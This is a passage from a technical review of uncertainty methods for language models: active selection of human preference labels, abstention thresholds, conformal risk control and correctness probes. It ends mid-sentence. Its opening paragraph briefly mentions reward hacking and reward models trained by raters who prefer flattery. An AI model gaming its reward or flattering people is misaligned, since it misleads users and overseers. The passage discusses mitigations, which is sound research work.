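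Researchers usually respond to disagreement among raters by modeling it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards according to both the model's uncertainty and the inconsistency of human annotations. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded preferences, because a single recorded choice looks the same whether the preference was 51% or 99%. Either change could make the 30% visible, as long as the developer keeps the individual judgments. Neither shows whether the majority or the minority is right, and neither helps if all the raters prefer flattery, because then there is no disagreement to model.

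Finding that kind of error requires evidence beyond the original labels. A developer could pair each of a sample of the optimized model's responses with a reference response, ask more careful or more expert raters to compare them, and count how often the raters prefer the optimized response. If they prefer it clearly less often than the lower bounds on the margins imply, the bounds have failed, though the developer couldn't tell from the count alone whether the error came from the variance or the objective.

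## Choosing which comparisons to ask people to label

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, work out that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take more than four years of full-time work. Many of those labels would add little, because the reward model can already predict the answer or the training data already contain plenty of similar pairs. Active learning uses error bars to find the pairs whose labels would add more:

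1. Train the reward model on the comparisons labelled so far.
2. Generate several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and pair them up.
3. Score every unlabelled pair by how informative its label is likely to be.
4. Ask people to label the highest-scoring pairs.
5. Add the new labels, retrain the model and repeat.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) draw 500 prompts in each round, with ten responses to each. That gives 45 pairs per prompt, or 22,500 candidate pairs, of which they label between 125 and 1,000. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) turns the loop into a pipeline that starts with no labels. It collects responses from several language models, computes an upper and a lower estimate of each reward, and lets the developer choose any selection rule that uses these estimates.

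Random selection is the natural baseline. It needs no error bars and almost no computation, and it spreads the labels over the whole pool.

### What each rule looks for

Let q be the difference between the final features of two responses, and H the matrix of the Bayesian linear head. The variance of the margin is v = qᵀH⁻¹q. If p is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first response, let w = p(1−p). This weight is 0.25 for a predicted tie and approaches zero as the answer becomes predictable.

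The simplest rule is to choose the pair with the largest v. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this can waste labels. If a margin's confidence interval is wide but lies entirely above zero, it is already clear which response people prefer. Zhao and Jun instead choose the pair with the most "remaining uncertainty", which is half the width of the interval minus the size of the estimated margin. This is positive only when the interval contains zero.

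**D-optimal design** takes its name from the determinant. The posterior's typical weights fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det H), so the rule chooses the pair that increases log det H the most. For a single pair, the increase is

$$\log\det(H+w\,qq^\top)-\log\det H=\log(1+wv)$$

A pair therefore scores well if the model is unsure of the margin but expects it to be small. Shen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either player is.

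**Expected information gain** is the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) estimates it by drawing many reward models from the posterior and using the BALD score to measure how much they disagree. Suppose half the sampled models give the first response a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%. The average is 50%, and the information gain is 0.53 bits. If every model gives it 50%, the average is the same but the gain is zero. The BALD score did little for Laplace-LoRA in Bayesian Adaptation Gym.

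When v is small, the information gain is about ½wv, so it ranks pairs in the same order as D-optimal design. When v is large, the two rankings can differ, because the answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit (0.69 nats), while log(1 + wv) has no upper limit.

**Posterior sampling**, also called Thompson sampling, draws one reward function from the posterior and picks the response that it scores highest. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, choose the first response in each comparison this way. They either draw the second from the strong candidates or take the response whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain, and a setting α mixes these two modes. Posterior sampling concentrates labels on responses that might be the best, which suits a developer who wants good responses.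 It is less suited to ruling out bad actions, because it teaches the model less about bad responses.

These rules can disagree about the same two pairs. Suppose pair A has an estimated margin of 0 and a variance of 1, while pair B has a margin of 3 and a variance of 4:

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance of the margin | 1 | 4 | B |
| D-optimal design | 0.223 | 0.166 | A |
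| Expected information gain (natural units) | 0.094 | 0.126 | B |
| Largest variance of the preference probability | 0.043 | 0.035 | A |
| Remaining uncertainty, with intervals of two standard deviations | 2 | 1 | A |

D-optimal design and information gain give different results here because D-optimal design computes w from the estimated margin alone. Information gain also accounts for the fact that B's true margin could easily be close to zero.

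### One D-optimal step

In the earlier example of 100 comparisons that differed only in their second feature, H was diag(1, 37). Suppose two new pairs are available and the model predicts a tie for both, so w = 0.25 for each.

The first pair differs by q = (0.5, 0). Its margin has a variance of 0.5²/1 = 0.25, and labelling it increases log det H by log(1 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.061. The second pair differs by (0, 0.6). Its margin has a variance of 0.6²/37 = 0.0097, and the gain is log(1 + 0.25 × 0.0097) = 0.0024. The gain from the first pair is about 25 times as large, although its features differ less, because no earlier comparison tested the first feature.

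Labelling the first pair changes H to diag(1.0625, 37), so one label removes only about 6% of that margin's variance. Fifty labels on near-copies of the pair would remove 76%, and the fiftieth would be a quarter as informative as the first. A developer who labels in large batches should therefore update H after each choice, without waiting for the labels, and hold w fixed until the next round of training.

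There are too many possible batches to find the best one exactly, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They imagine labelling every candidate, calculate for each pair how quickly the determinant would fall if that pair counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. A pair with many near-copies in the pool gets a low score because the copies already provide most of its information.

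### Errors of scale and errors of order

If every variance in this example were ten times larger, the two gains would be 0.485 and 0.024 instead of 0.061 and 0.0024, and we would still choose the first pair. Multiplying every v by the same positive number never changes a single choice, because log(1 + wv) increases with wv and the order of the wv values stays the same.

The scale of the variances has some effect within a batch. If the pool contained unlimited copies of both pairs, D-optimal design with the original H would choose the first kind 396 times before switching to the second. With variances ten times too large, it would switch after 40. Inflated error bars therefore make the rule spread its labels more evenly, which is a mild error.

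The remaining uncertainty rule, however, needs variances on the right scale, because it compares the width of an interval with the margin. In the table above, multiplying both variances by ten raises A's score from 2 to 6.3 and B's from 1 to 9.6, which reverses the choice.

An error in the order does more damage. If the developer replaced H with the matrix of individual responses from the same earlier example, diag(201, 19), the gains would be 0.0003 for the first pair and 0.0047 for the second. The rule would keep selecting the feature that the raters had already compared 100 times, and rescaling the variances would not correct this.

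### The first test on language reward models

Gleave and Irving ran an early test of active learning on reward models built from pretrained language models. They used a network with 417 million weights and a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096. The uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble whose members all started from the same pretrained model, not from linearization.

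None of the three selection rules tested was significantly better than random selection over five runs. The first rule chose comparisons with predictions closest to 50%, the second chose those with the largest variance in the preference probability, and the third used a form of posterior sampling.

The model's probabilities were well calibrated, so Gleave and Irving looked for another cause. They trained a model on the full dataset and used its predictions as the true probabilities, which let them measure the ensemble's error on each pair exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. They suspect the members were too similar because they all came from a single pretrained model.

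The task may also have left little room for improvement. Even after training on all 92,858 comparisons, a model of this size agreed with the human labellers only 62% of the time.

### Newer studies

More recent work mostly uses a posterior over a single network instead of an ensemble, and often uses the features of a much larger language model. Many of these studies also replace human labellers with another reward model, which makes experiments cheaper but may remove much of the noise that Gleave and Irving faced.

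| Study | Reward model | Source of labels | Was random selection a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Small network on embeddings from models with 2 to 8 billion weights | Reward models | Apparently, as the eighth of eight methods |
| Zhao and Jun | Linear head on a frozen model with 2 billion weights | Recorded human choices | Yes, with four other baselines |
| Cercola and colleagues | 70 million weights, with error bars on the last layer | A reward model | Yes |
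| Zhou and Biyik | Two hidden layers of 64 units | Simulated from the task's true reward | Yes, for each of five methods |

The four papers report accuracy, likelihood or the quality of chosen responses as the number of labels grows, but none gives a percentage of labels saved.

Shen and colleagues tested their methods on two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. D-optimal design did best and varied least between runs, both with and without information from earlier labels. It also did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Retraining took a few minutes because the language model that produced the embeddings stayed fixed. Comparing responses to different prompts improved every method.

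In Zhao and Jun's experiments, the new rule, which is based on remaining uncertainty, had the highest accuracy on held-out human comparisons, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well at first but then stopped improving, while choosing the predictions closest to 50% did poorly at first and caught up later. The new rule combines the two approaches by giving higher scores to comparisons with wide intervals and small margins. Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to choose the best of eight responses. The new rule did better than every baseline when two larger reward models were used to evaluate the choices, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

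Their theory shows that the choice of rule can greatly affect how many labels are needed. Suppose each of n features has its own pair, and all the margins are 1 except one, which is a small ε. A rule that always picks the widest interval needs roughly n/ε² labels to find every preference, while theirs needs n + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their rule needs fewer because it stops requesting labels for a pair once the preference is clear.

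Cercola and colleagues came closest to testing a Laplace approximation directly. They computed the exact Hessian for about 512 weights in the last layer and compared their rule for choosing pairs with drawing two responses at random. After 1,400 labels, accuracy averaged over three runs was 59.7% with the best setting of α and 56.1% with random pairs. After 3,500 labels, in a single run, it was 63.5% with their rule and 54.9% with random pairs.

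These gains are uncertain. The smaller experiment used 500 test prompts, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, and Cercola and colleagues picked the best α from the test results. The baseline was also slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that something other than the choice of pairs was limiting it. But all five settings of α beat the baseline in both experiments, including the one that chose opponents purely by variance, which did worst of the five in the larger experiment, with 58.7%. Sampling error may therefore not explain most of the improvement.

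Zhou and Biyik use an extended Kalman filter, a method from engineering that linearizes a model around its current estimate each time a new observation arrives. They restrict the weights to a 200-dimensional subspace, so the covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries. They update the matrix after each answer without going back to earlier answers. In 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the filter matched or beat a Laplace approximation, a deep ensemble and two other methods. It also ran about five times faster than the ensemble.

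Zhou and Biyik also tried each method with and without active selection. Expected information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random choice for all five methods. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random choice for at least one method. The networks have only a few thousand weights, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of current language models.

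### Random selection is a strong baseline

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. They trained language models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights by direct preference optimization (DPO), generating new responses as training went on. Their rule chose prompts for which the model's responses were hard to predict, then chose the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as it did with random pairs.

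This is weak evidence against linearized methods, because the rule uses no posterior and in one respect does the opposite of D-optimal design. At a margin of 4, w is 0.018, so for the same variance a label provides about a fourteenth as much information as it would for a predicted tie. The extra computing time also matters less when people provide the labels, since five minutes of a person's time usually costs more than scoring a few thousand pairs.

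The one benefit of selection was that it helped preserve scores on general benchmarks. In a harmlessness task, a model with 2 billion weights lost an average of 9.6 points on these benchmarks when trained on random pairs, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, but lost none when trained on actively selected pairs. Some of the runs with random pairs had collapsed, and the selection rule seems to have filtered out the pairs responsible. The effect was much smaller in stronger models.

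*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports a far more favourable result. Using Gemma language models, its system matched ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. The system models uncertainty about rewards and uses it to choose comparisons, but it also updates the reward model and the language model continually as labels arrive, and adds a small positive nudge to every training signal. Selection may therefore account for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels.

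### Evidence from models of atomic forces

Chemists train neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. The labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations, which take a lot of computing time but involve no disagreement between raters. Researchers can therefore compare every error bar with the actual error.

Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, do this for a network with 724,240 weights. For each arrangement of atoms they take the derivatives of the energy with respect to all the weights and compress them to 512 numbers by random projection. The standard formula for a linear model then gives the variance. After choosing an arrangement x*, they update the variance of every other candidate x without waiting for the label:

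$$v_{\text{new}}(x)=v(x)-\frac{c(x,x^*)^2}{\lambda+v(x^*)}$$

Here c is the posterior covariance between the two outputs and λ is the assumed noise variance. A near-copy of x* has a large covariance with x*, so its variance drops sharply and the rule next selects something different.

On Transition-1X, a dataset of chemical reactions, the method needed about 450 labels to reach an error that took an ensemble of three networks nearly 1,000. A complete run took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble. In a separate test on configurations near the point where a reaction happens, updating the variances within each batch of 50 reduced the final error from about 3 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole per ångström. Random selection did worse than the ensemble and both versions of the new method.

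The study also supports the claim that ranking examples correctly by uncertainty matters more than getting the size of the uncertainty right. After Ananth and Yue rescaled each method's error bars to fit the observed errors, Monte Carlo dropout had the best calibration of the five methods they compared. But its uncertainty estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the actual errors, compared with 0.68 for the linearized method and 0.64 for the ensemble. When they used dropout to choose the training data on Transition-1X, the error after 1,000 labels was six to seven times as large as with the linearized method.

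Reward models are a harder case because each comparison provides at most one bit and raters disagree. Random selection also wastes more labels on simulations of moving atoms than it would on varied prompts, because the simulations produce long runs of nearly identical arrangements. The result shows that error bars from a linearized network can be a good basis for choosing training data when the labels are reliable, but not how much of the advantage would remain with human judgments.

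### How selection goes wrong

**Noisy and unanswerable pairs.** A rule that chooses the predictions closest to 50% does not distinguish pairs that need more data from pairs on which people disagree. Gleave and Irving suspect this is why the rule failed for them, since the amount of noise varied a lot from pair to pair. Choosing pairs by remaining uncertainty has a milder version of this problem. If 88% of raters prefer the first joke, a handful of labels will put the margin two standard errors from zero, but if only 55% prefer it, that takes about 400 labels, which is rarely worthwhile just to learn which joke is slightly better.

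Posterior variance helps when raters disagree, because it shrinks as labels accumulate even if the labels are evenly split, but it doesn't help when raters can't judge. Suppose they can't tell which of two long proofs is correct and choose at random. The model learns to treat the proofs as equally good, and its error bar narrows around a margin of zero although one proof is wrong. Active selection can make this worse by sending raters more such pairs, since an unfamiliar pair with a predicted tie gets a high selection score. Allowing raters to answer "can't tell" would at least make these pairs visible.

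**Features that miss differences between responses.** If a frozen language model gives a good Welsh poem and a bad one the same final features, then q = 0 and the margin has no variance. D-optimal design will never choose that pair, and a linear head couldn't learn from its label. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on informative embeddings. Training the earlier layers can separate the poems, but it also changes the features of every previous comparison, so the developer has to recompute H. Cercola and colleagues train about 6 million weights in the last two layers, but their error bars cover only the 512 or so in the head. A developer can guard against these problems by using derivatives from all the layers, as Ananth and Yue do, or by choosing some of the pairs at random.

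Active selection makes the labelled pairs unrepresentative of the pool, so calibration measured on them can be badly wrong. Suppose a model is 90% confident on nine-tenths of all pairs and right on 90% of those, but 60% confident on the remaining tenth and right on only half. Its expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole pool is 0.01. If active selection picks only pairs from the difficult tenth, the measured ECE is 0.10. Fitting a temperature on those pairs would be worse still, because the best fit is an infinite temperature, which would reduce every confidence to 50%, including the 90% confidences that were accurate.

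The confidence bound that Zhao and Jun use holds only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier answers. One of their algorithms therefore ends by collecting a fresh label for every pair it selected in its main phase and fitting the final reward model to those labels alone. The bound then holds, but the algorithm needs twice as many labels for those pairs. Their simpler rule, which they tested on human comparisons, skips this step and so has no such guarantee. A Bayesian posterior doesn't need this correction if its model of the raters is right, but a developer can't assume that it is.

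The practical remedy is to set aside a random sample of pairs before selection starts and use it only for checking. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 1.8 percentage points. Labelling 500 pairs at five minutes each takes about 42 hours.

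## Deciding when a model should abstain

A developer also needs a random sample of labelled cases to decide which answers a model should withhold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between errors and rejected cases. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c, and the answer is right with probability p. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the model should answer only if p is at least 1 − c. If one wrong answer is as bad as ten abstentions, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

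Researchers now call this selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two standard measures for it. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those questions. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among answered questions.

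### The risk–coverage curve

Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises the error rate. Plotting the error rate against coverage at each threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. In the earlier example, a model gave 900 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 90 were wrong, and 100 answers at 0.60, of which 40 were wrong. A threshold of 0.9 gives 90% coverage and a 10% error rate, while answering everything raises the error rate to 13%.

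A perfect ranking would put all 870 right answers first, so the model could answer 87% of the questions without an error. At 90% coverage its error rate would be 3.3%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far a real model falls short of this ideal at each level of coverage. In this example, the gap at 90% coverage is 6.7 percentage points.

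The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) computes it as the average error rate over all coverage levels, where R(k/n) is the error rate among the k most confident of n answers:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}R\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Suppose four answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rates for the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC, which is their average, is 0.146. Ranking the wrong answer last would reduce it to 0.0625. Like AUROC, AURC averages over thresholds that a developer may never use. A developer who can tolerate a 1% error rate should look at the coverage available at that rate.

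A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" has a fixed coverage (the share of questions it answers), so it gives only one point on a plot of accuracy against coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares such models with confidence thresholds at the same coverage. Otherwise a model could appear more accurate just because it answers fewer questions.

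### Why a lower ECE may not help

In a two-class task, confidence is σ(|a|/T), where a is the logit and T the temperature. It increases with |a| at any temperature, so temperature scaling changes neither the ranking of the answers nor the curve. In the example, temperature scaling nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE), but the developer still has to choose between a 10% error rate at 90% coverage and a 13% error rate at full coverage.

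Better calibration does not necessarily improve the trade-off between risk and coverage, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does by making a model more willing to skip questions it would get wrong. With a fixed threshold of 0.92, the model in the example gives 900 answers before temperature scaling and none afterwards, because its highest confidence falls from 0.95 to about 0.90. Abstaining is correct, since neither group of answers is 92% accurate, but the model has only moved to a different point on the same risk-coverage curve. Calibration is useful because it lets a developer set the threshold directly from the relative harm of errors and abstentions.

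A language model's confidence scores can be well calibrated but still rank its answers poorly. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, tested the confidence of Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions and recalibrated it with isotonic regression. ECE fell from 0.258 to 0.013, the lowest of all the methods they tried on that model, but the original AUROC of 0.65 was the worst. Isotonic regression can't repair a poor ranking because it fits a curve that never decreases, which keeps the scores in the same order, apart from ties.

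Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to state their uncertainty as a number, each with a different reward. On school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, the first had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 33.3% and the second 3.2%, but their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.669 and 0.667.

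With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose one answer has a logit of 2.2 and three alternatives at 0, while another has a logit of 1 and only one non-negligible alternative, also at 0. Their confidences are 0.75 and 0.73, but at a temperature of 2 they become 0.50 and 0.62, which reverses their order. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on three image classifiers, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) but left the shortfall from a perfect ranking almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that shortfall the most.

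### How a variance can change the order

Unlike a single temperature, the probit formula can change how answers rank by confidence, even in a two-class task. For example, an answer with a logit of 3 and a variance of 10 gets a probability of 0.79, which is lower than the 0.88 for an answer with a logit of 2 and no variance. Ignoring the variance would raise the first answer's probability to 0.95 and rank it above the second.

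Suppose half the questions are of each kind and the developer wants 50% coverage. If the variances are right, the true accuracies are 79% and 88%, and using the variances to choose which questions to answer cuts the error rate on those answers from 21% to 12%. If the variances are meaningless and the plain confidences are right, using the variances raises the error rate from 5% to 12%. A method that adds random variances could therefore do worse than plain confidence.

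The final probability from the probit formula is a better score for abstention than the epistemic variance v(x) alone, because it includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. When a model has plenty of data on a question whose outcome is a coin flip, v(x) is close to zero but the answer is wrong half the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared Laplace approximations, dropout and ensembles on image classification and concluded that total uncertainty is the right criterion for selective prediction.

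### Setting the threshold on held-out data

If a developer can't trust the stated probabilities, labelled data can set the threshold instead. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, use a simple procedure:

1. Collect questions with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. Record the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
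3. For each possible threshold, calculate the error rate among the answers above it.
4. Choose the threshold with the highest coverage whose error rate is within the target.

The chosen threshold is likely to look slightly better than it is, because the developer picked it partly for its luck on these questions. Conformal methods add a correction for this. Let n be the number of held-out questions and w(t) the number that the model answers wrongly at threshold t. The standard conformal rule chooses the lowest threshold for which

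$$\frac{w(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new question as an error. With 1,000 held-out questions and a limit α of 5%, the rule allows 49 wrong answers. The chance that the model answers a new question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible held-out samples.

This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers only 20% of the questions, up to a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the 5% limit. To limit the share of answers that are wrong, a developer can choose the threshold on one half of the held-out data and use the other half to calculate an upper bound on that share.

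Both approaches assume that new questions resemble the held-out ones. The conformal proof requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. That fails if users start asking about a new subject or change their questions in response to the model's refusals. Rabanser and Papernot found that as image corruptions became more severe, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell further below the ideal. The threshold was then wrong, and the ranking was also worse.

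The overall error rate can also be low while the rate for one group is much higher. If 95% of questions are in English with a 3% error rate and 5% are in Welsh with a 43% error rate, the overall rate is 5%. Group-conditional conformal methods are designed to give each group its own guarantee, but they need enough labelled questions from each group.

### How many answers it takes to show a low error rate

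Suppose a developer fixes the threshold, checks n fresh accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no errors. Checking them takes 250 hours at five minutes each. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700 answers. If the model answers only a fifth of all questions, the developer must run about 15,000 questions to collect 3,000 accepted answers, although only the accepted ones need checking.

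Testing is impractical for a system whose errors could be catastrophic, since showing an error rate of one in a million would take three million answers without an error. A Laplace approximation can give a probability that small from far less data, but only by assuming that the posterior is Gaussian and the network is linear in its weights. These assumptions failed in the tails for the two-weight ReLU network.

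### Linearized estimates and linear probes

No one seems to have published a risk–coverage curve for Laplace-LoRA or a last-layer Laplace approximation on a language model. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists Laplace-LoRA in its survey as evaluated only for calibration. The paper's own comparison of 16 methods on questions answered without written reasoning includes no Bayesian method. Samplawski and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark of uncertainty methods for language models also left out Bayesian methods, but their own benchmark does not test abstention. The closest evidence from a classification task comes from Wilson and colleagues, who used linearized variances to identify GPT-2's mistakes on film reviews with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84.

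The linear-probe study by Dakhmouche and colleagues also uses Bayesian linear models, but it does something different from linearizing the network. For each layer l, it predicts how much each activation (one of the numbers that the layer computes) changes from the layer before:

$$h_i^{(l)}-h_i^{(l-1)} = w_0+w^\top h^{(l-1)}+\text{noise}$$

Dakhmouche and colleagues fit this regression twice, once on questions the model answered correctly and once on questions it got wrong. For a new question, they calculate how much better the first regression fits the activations than the second does. A sparse logistic regression then combines the most informative of these comparisons into one score.

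Linearization treats the network's output as linear in the network's weights, and its posterior describes the uncertainty in those weights. The layer-by-layer method is linear in the activations, and its uncertain weights w belong to a regression separate from the network. Fitting the regression also requires labels showing which of the model's past answers were right, whereas a Laplace approximation requires only the original training data.

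The table gives AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on MMLU. Softmax confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, and each of the other methods uses this probability as an additional input.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| Probe on raw activations | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
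| Bayesian regression by layer | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| Ordinary regression by layer | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

Ordinary regression and a probe trained directly on the activations do as well here as the Bayesian treatment. The regressions had almost 100,000 training questions, so the posterior over w was probably too narrow to affect the results. The large improvement for Qwen3-8B shows that activations can contain information about errors that the softmax confidence lacks, but the gains for the other three models are small. Dakhmouche and colleagues also trained and scored the final step on separate parts of the same test set, so the results don't show how the probe would do on a different kind of question.

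### Free-form answers

A generated answer is a sequence of tokens, and *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) gives the standard formula for its probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

If each of an answer's 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, that exact wording has a probability of 0.36. The answer may still be almost certain to be right if the remaining 0.64 belongs to other ways of stating the same fact.

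How a developer combines token probabilities can matter as much as which confidence measure they choose. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. When the model answered only the 80% of questions with the highest confidence (80% coverage), its error rate was 36.9% using the average log-probability per token as the confidence and 27.1% using the model's judgment of its own answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the error rates were 44.4% with the average log-probability, 39.5% with the model's own judgment, and 37.5% with the total log-probability.

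Linearized methods estimate a variance for each token's score, but these variances don't combine into the probability that the answer is wrong. The scores depend on the same weights, so their errors are correlated. If 100 token scores each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.01 when the errors are independent and about 0.5 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Even the correct variance of an answer's log-probability would only describe how much that value might change with more training data. A false answer repeated often in the training data could have a high probability and a small variance.

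Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, come closest to directly testing linearization on generated answers. They linearize the average probability of an answer's tokens, which accounts for correlations between the tokens, and assume that the weights are independent and have equal variance. The epistemic variance is then proportional to the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖², which takes a single backward pass to compute.

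Assigning every parameter the same variance gives a linearized error bar that ignores the training data. An English essay and a Welsh poem with gradients of the same length would get the same value, however many English essays the model had trained on. Grünefeld and colleagues defend this simplification because the training data of large models are usually unavailable, and substitute data can distort the estimate. They tested it on a small text classifier for which they had all the training data. The equal-variance estimates had a rank correlation of 0.979 with estimates from a curvature matrix built from all the data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for matrices built from a single topic.

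They then tested how well each score separated right from wrong answers on two question sets. P(True) comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, comes from sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy of the group shares. The aleatoric score is the average of p(1 − p) over the tokens. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four language models.

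| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic, ‖g‖² | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Most of the combined score's success comes from p(1 − p), which doesn't involve linearization. Adding ‖g‖² made a statistically significant difference only on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the gradient alone performed close to chance. One likely reason is that, for a yes-or-no output, the gradient of the probability contains the factor p(1 − p). If the logit is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases, ‖g‖² is about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so confident mistakes get low uncertainty scores. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that results vary too much between models to be relied on for individual answers. They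 left out the Laplace approximation because of the problem with substitute data.

The rival methods may also have been unusually weak in this test. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 on TriviaQA in this test, 0.79 to 0.84 in Dakhmouche and colleagues' experiments, and 0.75 to 0.88 in Phillips and colleagues'. The models and procedures differ, so we can't tell how the gradient score would compare in the other two settings. Dakhmouche and colleagues also tried a probe on the model's activations, without the layer-by-layer regressions. It had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 and beat both semantic entropy and P(True) on all four models.

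Methods that compare several sampled answers are strong baselines too. In tests by Ou and colleagues on questions answered without written reasoning, two measures of agreement between samples had the best overall rank across seven metrics. Such methods have trouble detecting errors that the model repeats. If seven of ten samples say Paris and three say Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.61, but if all ten give the same wrong city, it is zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds token probabilities from the sampled answers and still finds these consistent errors difficult to identify.

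When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a threshold on semantic entropy can't filter that answer out. Suppose all the samples agree on 40% of questions, and 15% of those answers are wrong. The right and wrong answers all have zero entropy, so the model can't get its error rate below 15% without abstaining on everything. Phillips and colleagues found this pattern for Ministral-8B on biomedical questions. When they set thresholds for strict error targets, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. Part of that gap may come from their scoring, which records the model's overall error rate when a method accepts no answers.

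Adding a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether its answer will be right brought the error rates closer to the targets. The probe needs labelled answers, and combining it with semantic entropy did not reliably help on the hardest question set.

A linearized variance would also suit a correctness probe. The probe is a logistic regression with one logit for the whole answer, so the last-layer formula applies directly and the wording of the answer no longer matters. The variance would be large for questions whose activations differ from those in the probe's training data, and the probit formula would then lower the confidence. None of these studies tried this combination. A useful experiment would plot the probe's risk–coverage curve with and without the variance, first on familiar questions and then on a subject missing from the probe's training data.

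## Flagging unusual inputs

Besides withholding doubtful answers, developers want to flag inputs unlike the training data, even when the answer looks right, because tests on ordinary inputs are weak evidence of how the model behaves on unusual ones. Linearized variance is a natural score for this because it can be large even when the model is confident.

### Variance as a novelty score

Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix and uᵢ the corresponding directions in weight space. We can then rewrite the linearized variance as

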